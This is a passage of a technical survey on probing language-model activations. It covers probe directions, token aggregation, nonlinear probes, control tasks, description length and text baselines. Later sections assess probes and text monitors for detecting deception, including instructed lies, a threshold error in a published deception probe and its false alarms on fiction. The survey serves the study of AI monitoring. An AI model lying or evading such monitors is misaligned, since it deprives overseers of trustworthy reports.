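The difference of means points along (1, 0), so it ignores the second dimension, which has the same average in both classes. Discriminant analysis gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8). The second dimension cannot separate the classes by itself, but it shares much of its noise with the first, so subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first cancels noise. The two classes' average scores differ by 2 along both directions, but the standard deviation of the scores within each class is 1 for the difference of means and 0.6 for discriminant analysis.

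For normally distributed scores, AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. This gives Φ(1.41) = 0.92 for the difference of means and Φ(2.36) = 0.99 for discriminant analysis.

If the correlation vanishes in new data, subtracting the second dimension adds noise, and the standard deviation of the discriminant scores rises from 0.6 to 1.28. The table also includes a direction halfway between the two, which comes from shrinkage with α = 0.5.

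| Direction | Correlation 0.8, as in training | No correlation | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Shrinkage, (1, −0.4) | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Discriminant analysis, (1, −0.8) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The probe fitted by discriminant analysis is more accurate because it uses a correlation in the training data that is unrelated to the concept, and its accuracy falls further when that correlation changes. It would always score higher in a test on data of the same kind as the training data. In this example, shrinkage keeps most of the gain in accuracy and limits the loss.

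Something similar may have happened in the medical experiment. On clinical notes, the style where the probes did worst, the difference of means beat logistic regression in all four models, by an average of 0.070 AUROC. Mishra and colleagues suggest the L2 penalty made the logistic probe fit textbook prose too closely. But the penalty seems more likely to have been too weak, since a stronger one moves logistic regression towards the difference of means. They trained on 800 examples with thousands of dimensions and used one fixed penalty strength.

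The difference of means also has a weakness, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two classes. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for six properties related to how models monitor themselves. The mean differences mostly shared one component, which reflected whether the prompt had been modified at all. Trained probes gave six nearly perpendicular directions. This is only modest evidence that the probes found six separate properties, since random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

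Comparing two probes by the angle between them can also mislead, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) weights the comparison by the covariance M of the new data:

similarity = uᵀMv / (√(uᵀMu) × √(vᵀMv))

Here u is the original probe's direction and v is the direction of a probe trained on the new data. Across datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, the original probe's AUROC on new data was a nearly linear function of this similarity. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found in simulations that the similarity also predicts performance for discriminant analysis. The similarity helps explain why a probe failed, but it cannot replace labelling new data, because v has to come from labelled examples.

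### Combining the scores of many tokens

A label usually applies to a whole text, while the model has an activation for every token. There are several ways to combine T tokens into one score, where token t has activation xₜ and score sₜ. The last two columns of the table show the results when one token scores 5 and the others, including the last, score −1.

| Method | Formula | 4 tokens | 100 tokens |
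|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_T | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_T) / T | 0.5 | −0.94 |
| Maximum | the largest sₜ | 5 | 5 |
| Attention | a₁s₁ + … + a_T s_T | 4.22 | 0.01 |

The attention method learns a second direction, q, that determines how much each token counts:

aₜ = e^(q·xₜ) / (e^(q·x₁) + … + e^(q·x_T))

The weights add up to 1. In the example, q·x is 3 for the telling token and 0 for the rest. The telling token therefore receives 87% of the weight among 4 tokens but only 17% among 100.

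The last token works well when the prompt ends with a question about the property, because the model is then more likely to gather the relevant information there. Mishra and colleagues ended every prompt by asking whether the answer was medically correct. The mean over tokens suits properties that are present throughout a text, but a long harmless stretch can hide a short harmful one. The maximum over tokens finds the short stretch, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Attention can learn which tokens matter, but it has more weights to fit and can also miss a single relevant token in a very long input.

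For a linear probe, averaging the activations and then scoring the average gives the same result as scoring each activation and then averaging the scores. If a builder takes the maximum instead of the average, or uses a nonlinear probe, the order of these steps changes the result, so it has to be the same in training and deployment.

### Multilayer and polynomial probes

A linear probe fails when a property depends on an interaction between features rather than on their sum. In the Othello model, for example, whether a square holds a black piece depends on whether the piece belongs to the player to move and on that player's colour. If each is a feature with value 1 or −1, the colour of the piece is their product, and no straight line separates black from white.

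A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network that can represent such combinations:

s = w·ReLU(Wx + c) + b

The matrix W computes many scores, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and w combines the results. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 256 of these intermediate scores, and Mishra and colleagues used 128.

Polynomial probes multiply activation values together directly. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start from a linear probe and add terms for pairs of dimensions, triples and so on. Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 dimensions, so a separate weight for every ordered pair would already mean 29 million weights. They therefore build each term from a limited number of directions:

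s = b + w·x + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·x)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to the highest degree, and r runs over the directions u for that degree. Two directions are enough for the Othello product, since x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². With a highest degree of 5 and 64 directions per degree, the Gemma probe has 1.4 million weights, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

Oldfield and colleagues train the terms one degree at a time and freeze the earlier ones, so the probe still works without the later ones. A monitor can therefore compute the linear part first and add terms only while the predicted probability of harm remains close to 0.5. On Gemma-3-27B, this often matched the full polynomial while using slightly more weights per prompt, on average, than the linear probe.

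### When nonlinearity pays

Oldfield and colleagues trained these probes to recognise harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with 86,800 training examples. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts flagged. On the test set, the polynomial probe scored 0.04 to 1.35 points out of 100 higher than the linear probe across four models. The gap between validation and test scores was much larger, at around 97 versus 87.

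Some of that small gain depends on the layer. For Llama-3.2-3B, the main comparison considered layers 16 and 20, and the polynomial probe scored 84.48 against the linear probe's 83.24. In a wider sweep, both probes did best on validation data at layer 12, where their test scores were 84.78 and 84.62. Moving the linear probe to layer 12 therefore improved the score more than replacing it with a polynomial at layer 16 did.

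The strongest evidence for the polynomial probe comes from data it was not trained on. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the Gemma polynomial caught 82% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 8% of the others, while the linear probe caught 79% and wrongly flagged 13%. A different threshold could not explain this, because the polynomial did better on both measures. A simpler probe is therefore not always more robust, though this result comes from one layer of one model.

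Elsewhere, MLPs have rarely helped much. In the medical experiment, the MLP gained 0.037 AUROC on average. Mishra and colleagues do not consider this gain meaningful because the confidence intervals nearly always overlapped, but with only 200 test examples per style, overlapping intervals cannot rule out a small real advantage. In the comparison across English, Hindi and their mixture, the MLP's largest gain in 18 settings was 0.030, and in the worst case the AUROC fell from 0.893 to 0.699. An MLP can also memorise its training examples. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), an MLP that seemed to decode the colours of objects did no better than the same network trained on shuffled labels.

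Lugoloobi and colleagues seem to have found a clear exception. They asked models each question several times and trained probes to predict whether the majority answer would be correct. Linear probes and MLPs scored about the same in most of the maths settings. But for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.64 and the MLP's was 0.76. They suggest that longer reasoning preserves the information about success but makes it harder to read with a linear probe.

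These two figures are averages over three test sets, and the separate results point to another explanation.

| Test set | Questions | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

The linear probe did better on both large sets, and the MLP's whole advantage comes from AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. The model answered all but two of these correctly (93.3%), so the AUROC is computed from 56 pairs of one failure and one success. The linear probe ordered 21 of these pairs correctly and the MLP 48. Moving one failed question from one end of the ranking to the other would change the AUROC by 0.5.

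A second result counts against a hidden nonlinear signal. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict the share of correct answers at the same reasoning setting, the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.40 for the linear probe and 0.11 for the MLP. They conclude that the MLP's recovery depends on the task.

There is better evidence that the linear probe gets worse with more reasoning, though it did not do so on every dataset. Its AUROC was 0.793 at the lowest reasoning setting and 0.691 at the highest on 2,975 questions from a school mathematics competition, but it stayed at about 0.85 on MATH. To find out whether a nonlinear probe can recover what the linear one loses, researchers would need a test set on which the reasoning model fails hundreds of times.

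## Checking that the score comes from the model and not from the probe or the text

A probe can score well on a properly separated test set even if the language model computes little about the property. The probe may have learned the task itself, using the activations only to identify words and memorising a label for each. Or the label may be obvious from the text, so a classifier with no access to the model could also predict it.

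A probe can score well on part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on, regardless of what the model has learned about grammar. Most English words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe that can recognise "table" from its activation, and memorised during its training that "table" is a noun, will usually be right.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by training it on labels that the language model cannot have learned. For part-of-speech tagging, they built this control task as follows:

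1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Give each word one of the 45 tags at random, drawing common tags more often so that the overall proportions stay similar.
3. Label every occurrence of the word with its random tag, regardless of context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on these labels, using the same activations, and test it on new sentences.

A probe can learn these tags because they are consistent, but it has to memorise each word's tag separately. Its accuracy on the control task therefore suggests how much of its accuracy on the real task could come from memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang calculated it for probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

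| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |

The large MLP is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, and it can memorise random tags almost as well as it learns real ones. Cutting it to 10 hidden units barely lowers its accuracy and makes it much more selective. Dropout, a common remedy that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

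Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

A probe must identify a word before it can memorise the word's tag, so control accuracy does not depend on the probe alone. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags. Judged by selectivity, it would have ranked last among the probes compared, although the study's other experiments suggested the opposite.

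A control task also requires that the items given random labels appear in both the training and test data. This works for words, but whole prompts usually don't recur, and a probe can't predict random labels for prompts it has never seen. Someone probing for a property of whole texts has to ask what else the probe could memorise, such as the topic, source or template.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen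 2.5 7B, so they must have detected more than position.

### Description length

A probe's accuracy after full training doesn't show how hard the task was to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difficulty by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.07 bits at p = 0.95.

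Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the cost of the probe has to count as well. The online code includes it indirectly:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, the training method and the random seed, and divide the labels into blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels.
3. Both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
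4. Alice uses that probe's probabilities to encode the next block, and they repeat steps 3 and 4 until she has sent everything.

If the first block has t₁ of the n labels, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ)

where the sum covers labels t₁ + 1 to n, and pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the probe trained on the earlier blocks gives to the correct label. The invented example below has 16 yes-or-no labels. The probabilities are the same for every label in a block.

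| Labels sent | Probability, real labels | Bits | Probability, control labels | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.5 (no probe) | 2.00 | 0.5 (no probe) | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 2.95 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Total | | 3.84 | | 7.54 |

The two probes do equally well on the last block, so their final scores would look the same. But the control labels take almost twice as many bits to encode, because the probe needed more examples to learn them.

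Voita and Titov found a similar pattern in ELMo's input layer. An MLP probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but encoding the real tags took 173,000 bits, compared with 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was always shorter for the real ones. Code lengths grow with the number of labels, so they are only comparable on the same dataset.

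### Whether activations can hold more than their input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that it makes no sense to ask whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has learned the task. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, I(T; R), which is how much knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the property T. Their argument compares R with the sentence S:

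- Layers never add information about the input, as Alain and Bengio noted, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
- Different sentences almost certainly produce different activations, so in principle someone could recover S from R. Therefore I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).
- The two quantities must be equal.

If so, the activations of BERT, another 2018 language model, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentence does, and a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about BERT. Researchers would also have no reason to prefer simple probes, because the most accurate probe gives the closest estimate of that information. Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

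Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show the limits of their definition. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. In English, the remaining uncertainty about a word's tag was 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT, but BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. BERT's activations also identify the word, so in theory it can't do worse than fastText, but a probe trained on limited data can't extract all the information in them. Pimentel and colleagues recognise this and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

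Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that mutual information is the wrong target. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the decrypted version, but only the decrypted version is any use to a reader without the key. Their alternative comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). It counts only the information that a chosen family of functions V, such as all linear probes, can extract:

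usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average −log₂ p(correct label) that any function in V can achieve from R, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity without R. Under this definition, a model's layers can create usable information by making a property easier to read.

This reply seems right, and *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) similarly proposes a measure that limits the available data and allows for processing to add information. But the original objection still matters in practice because the input always contains the information, so a probe's score means little without a comparison to what a similar classifier can extract from the input.

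Subtracting one score from the other can mislead if the two classifiers succeed on different examples. Suppose a layer encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words. It would score worse than word identity alone, although it contains exactly what word identity lacks. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline features B to both probes:

gain = score of a probe on B and the activations − score of a probe on B alone

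ELMo's second layer gained 0.16 bits of information about part of speech over the input layer when measured by simple subtraction, and 0.20 bits when measured by conditional probing.

### What a classifier can find in the text

The text baseline that needs the least compute uses word counts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) turns each prompt into a list with one number per vocabulary word. The number is the word's count, reduced if the word occurs in most prompts and increased if it is rare (TF-IDF weighting). A logistic regression learns from these lists, just as a probe learns from activations. The study also tried word pairs, short character sequences and prompt length alone, and the character sequences worked best.

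The gap between such a baseline and the activation probe depends on the concept and the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier detected Gemma-3-12B's sycophantic answers to factual questions with an AUROC of 0.97. The gap was 0.01 to 0.03 on the study's two Gemma datasets and 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B. Sentiment showed a larger gap in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), where the probe scored 0.97 and TF-IDF, which cannot handle phrases such as "not bad", scored 0.83.

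A text classifier needs as many labels as the probe for a fair comparison. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the TF-IDF score for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. The classifier also needs all the text the model has processed. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes beat a classifier trained on the prompt only modestly before the model reasons, but substantially afterwards. By then the activations also reflect the written reasoning, so a classifier given both the prompt and the reasoning might close part of the gap.

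*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts the strongest baseline's score from the probe's best score, and reports and counts only this margin as evidence of information inside the model. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat TF-IDF by at least 10 percentage points.

Embeddings make a somewhat stronger baseline than counts, because words with similar meanings have similar vectors. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for information about authorship, averages the model's input embeddings over the text, before any layer has processed them. Like counts, this average ignores word order, which a separate model that embeds whole passages would take into account.

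None of these classifiers can check a fact or follow an argument, so a probe for deception should also be compared with a language model that reads the same transcript. *Caught in the Act* (2025) calls such a model the natural baseline. But a model that is only prompted has not been trained on the probe's labels, and the probe may do better only because of that training. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) therefore includes fine-tuned models as well as prompted ones. It also found that combining a probe with a language model often worked better than using either alone, which suggests that they pick up partly different information. Activation verbalisers, which describe activations in words, need a similar comparison, because their descriptions may repeat what was obvious from the text.

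### How much activations add for detecting deception

*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes direct comparisons between probes and text monitors as mixed. One of the most relevant is *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), it compared text monitors combined with deception probes against the text monitors alone. Conditional probing uses the same logic. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) summarises the finding as a weak advantage for probes over monitors that lack access to activations.

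Goyal and colleagues then measured the gain from access one level at a time. They used transcripts in which a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the user asked whether a statement was true. Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters produced the answers. An answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer that it otherwise got right. The classifier received the following information, with each level added to the ones before:

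1. word counts from the question and the reply;
2. a summary of the probabilities the model gave to the words of its reply;
3. hidden states from six depths, starting near the output and working back.

Access to the first hidden layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer, the average was 0.92 from only 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. One layer and 3,000 transcripts gave 0.98. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral, where word counts alone reached 0.78, and 0.08 on Gemma, where they reached 0.91.

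These gains probably overstate what activations add to text, because the text classifier was weak. Its only input was compressed word counts, which cannot show whether "true" is the right answer to a particular question, though a capable language model could often work this out. The input also left out the system prompt, while Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden states may reflect it. A reader with the whole transcript could probably identify nearly every lie in this dataset, so activations would add little.

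A better test would use lies that the transcript does not reveal. When Goyal and colleagues tried their trained classifiers on other kinds of lies, the average AUROC with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where models chose a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions, the classifiers did best with word probabilities and got worse with hidden states, ending near chance for Llama and Mistral. So a probe trained on instructed lies may not recognise other kinds, though one trained on those kinds might still find them in the activations.

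Contrast pairs can keep the wording of the reply from revealing the label. Natarajan and colleagues, like Bajwa and Poesio, pair the same unfinished fact with an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive. A classifier that read only the reply would therefore score at chance, but one that also read the instruction could get the label from it.

### The same network with random weights

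A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words in the input, and probes on them can do surprisingly well. When Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer.

Description length separates trained and random networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another of Voita and Titov's tagging experiments, accuracy was 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors. The description length was 192,000 bits for the trained version and 294,000 bits for the random one.

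*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the comparison with 100 random networks, which shows how much the baseline varies by chance. A trained network that was no better than the random ones would outscore all 100 by luck about 1 time in 101. In one experiment, a linear probe on the last layer of the random networks explained about 38% of the variation in a spatial property. The random networks kept the trained word embeddings, so someone who compared the trained network only with guessing would have wrongly credited this 38% to its trained layers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies a similar check to sparse autoencoders.

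### Baselines to report

All the baselines need the same training and test splits as the probe. Only the random-weight network requires running a second version of the model, and it needs no training apart from the probe's.

| Baseline | How to build it | What the probe rules out by clearly beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Always predict the commonest label | High accuracy that comes only from unequal class sizes |
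| Control task | Train the same probe on random but consistent labels | Memorising labels for recurring words, topics or positions |
| Word counts and length | Train a logistic regression on TF-IDF features and on text length | Telltale words, phrases or lengths |
| Text embedding | Train the same classifier on averaged word vectors or a passage embedding | General topic and word meaning |
| Language-model reader | Fine-tune a capable model on the same labels and give it everything the probed model read | Anything that reader can infer from the text |
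| Text features without activations | Compare with a classifier that has the same text features and the activations | Activations that only repeat what the text features already provide |
| Random weights | Train the same probe on many untrained copies of the network | Scores that come from the architecture and word vectors, without trained layers |

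## Checking that the probe detects the named concept and not a correlate

A probe that clearly beats all of these baselines must be using something the trained model computes, but that may not be the named concept. For example, the activations for a deceptive answer also carry information about its topic, its style and the instructions before it. A probe can use any of these that correlates with the label in the training data.

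### How a correlate enters a probe

With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, many directions separate the examples by label. If the concept and a correlate both predict the label, the fitted direction usually mixes them.

Suppose each activation has a concept part, c, and a correlate part, s, each either 1 or −1. Positive examples have c = 1. In the training data, s always equals c, so a probe with score c + 2s and a probe with score s both separate the examples perfectly. The table gives the AUROC of each probe on different test data, counting ties as half.

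| Test data | Probe scoring c + 2s | Probe scoring s alone |
|---|---|---|
| s equals c, as in training | 1 | 1 |
| s is the same for every example | 1 | 0.5 |
| s is independent of c | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| s is the opposite of c | 0 | 0 |

Testing the probe with the correlate held fixed shows whether it detects the concept at all, and letting the correlate vary shows how much it interferes. An AUROC far below 0.5 often means that a correlate's association with the concept has reversed. The probe's score may still depend on the concept, as it does for a probe that scores c + 2s, where c is the concept and s is the correlate.

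There are four tests to run, roughly in this order:

1. **New topics and formats.** Hold out a whole dataset, topic or template instead of a random share of the examples.
2. **Negated statements.** Insert "not" into each statement and reverse its label. Almost all the words stay the same, so only a probe that follows the meaning will reverse its scores correctly.
3. **Sets that separate the concept from a correlate.** Fix the suspected correlate, or make it independent of the label.
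4. **Harmless look-alikes.** Collect texts that resemble the positive examples but lack the concept, such as fiction for a deception probe, and count the false alarms.

The first test can show that the probe is using a correlate nobody suspected, but it does not identify that correlate. To run the other three tests, researchers have to guess what the probe might be using.

### Language proficiency and held-out collections

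*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) shows how much the first test can change a result. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trained probes to predict a language learner's level (beginner to advanced) from an essay. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, five types of probe, and seven embedding models, which turn a text into a vector. They tested the probes on a random fifth of the essays, then trained on eight collections and tested on the ninth.

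The scores below are quadratic weighted kappas, which measure agreement with the official levels and penalise large errors most. Chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The baseline uses only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

| Classifier | Random test essays | Held-out collection |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, on average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |
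| Difference | 0.141 | 0.043 |

When tested on a new collection of essays, the probes lose about 35% of their score and most of their lead over three simple measurements. The correlate is probably the collection itself, because some collections contain essays from only a few levels. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 belong to just two levels. In an English collection where everyone answered the same prompt, only one of the 488 essays is below the third level. A probe can therefore narrow down an essay's level by recognising Italian or that prompt.

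Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that these models do not straightforwardly encode proficiency in a form that holds across languages. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that probes trained on these collections fail to find such an encoding. The collections also rate essays differently: one ranks pairs of essays, and another takes the level from the course the learner attended. Even a perfect probe would therefore disagree with some labels.

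### Truth probes and negation

The second test, which comes from early work on truth, is whether a probe still works on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on activations to separate true statements from false ones. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that these probes misclassified negated versions of their training statements. A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" correctly but fails on "Paris is not in France" has not learned to detect truth in general.

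Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained such failures with two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but reverses for negated statements. If t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, a linear probe's score is roughly

score = t × (g + n × r)

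where g and r are the amounts of the general and the reversing direction in the probe. In a training set without negations, n is always 1, so nothing in the data distinguishes the two directions. If the probe ends up with g = 1 and r = 2, a true affirmative statement scores 3, but a true negated statement scores −1 and a false negated one scores 1. This is the last row of the first table, where the correlate is the opposite of the concept. Training on both affirmative and negated statements favours a probe with r near zero.

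*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2024) tested whether truth probes transfer between sets of statements on different subjects. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that probes can pick up another correlate, the probability of the text, instead of its truth. These studies are now useful mainly for their testing methods, because the short factual statements they used are much simpler than the lies in later benchmarks.

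### Contrast-consistent search

Labels can reflect human errors as well as correlates of the concept, so some researchers tried to find representations of truth in models without using labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

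CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and saves the activation for each. The most obvious difference between the two is the final word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". It then fits a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising

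L = (1/n) Σᵢ { [pᵢ⁺ − (1 − pᵢ⁻)]² + min(pᵢ⁺, pᵢ⁻)² }

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second part penalises a pair in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The prediction for a question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

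CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that each answer came up half the time, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tested models on prompts that put questions with wrong answers before the real question. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could find knowledge in a model even when the model's answers are wrong.

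Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss does not single out knowledge. Take any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. Now set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h:

- The first part of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0.
- The second part is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two is always zero.
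- The prediction is (h + h)/2 = h.

A probe for word count therefore has a perfect loss. The second theorem shows that, with a symmetrical version of the loss, any CCS probe can be converted into one that predicts any other property and has the same loss. The theorems prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe can predict a given property only if the activations encode it in a suitable form. But if the loss is no lower for knowledge than for other properties, something else must determine which property CCS finds.

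Experiments suggest that contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds whatever feature is most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla-70B about the sentiment of film reviews and ended each prompt with a randomly chosen word, either "Banana" or "Shed". CCS and two standard unsupervised methods predicted sentiment no better than chance. In many of the 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's starting weights, CCS predicted the random word with 100% accuracy.

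A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copies. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her view several times. When the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, nearly half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on texts where those views were relevant.

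The contrast pairs probably account for most of CCS's performance, with the consistency loss adding little. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Emmons (2023), which found that taking the direction of greatest variation between the paired activations is 97–98% as effective as CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference within each pair, but that the next most salient difference may not be knowledge.

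Farquhar and colleagues expect a related problem to persist in methods that come after CCS. A model that can simulate other people's beliefs may represent them in much the same way as its own, and both sets of beliefs would satisfy the same logical rules.

### Deception probes and their false alarms

Research on deception mostly went back to training probes on labeled data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained the probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, the same kind that Bajwa and Poesio used. Natarajan and colleagues report that this probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on test scenarios such as concealing insider trading.

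The deception probe is best known for catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges each answer by its average token score. When they set the threshold from averages, the share of deceptive answers caught on the role-playing set fell to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

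Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe flagged many innocent pieces of fiction. They also cite a 2024 analysis by Levy, which concluded that similar classifiers mainly distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. The training pairs could produce this because the deceptive instruction, which begins "Pretend you are a deceptive person", asks the model to play a role. The honest instruction also includes "pretend", but an honest person stating facts is close to how the model normally behaves.

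In one false alarm, the prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson and told it to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. This is consistent with the probe responding to instructions to mislead, whether or not the model follows them.

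### Wider benchmarks

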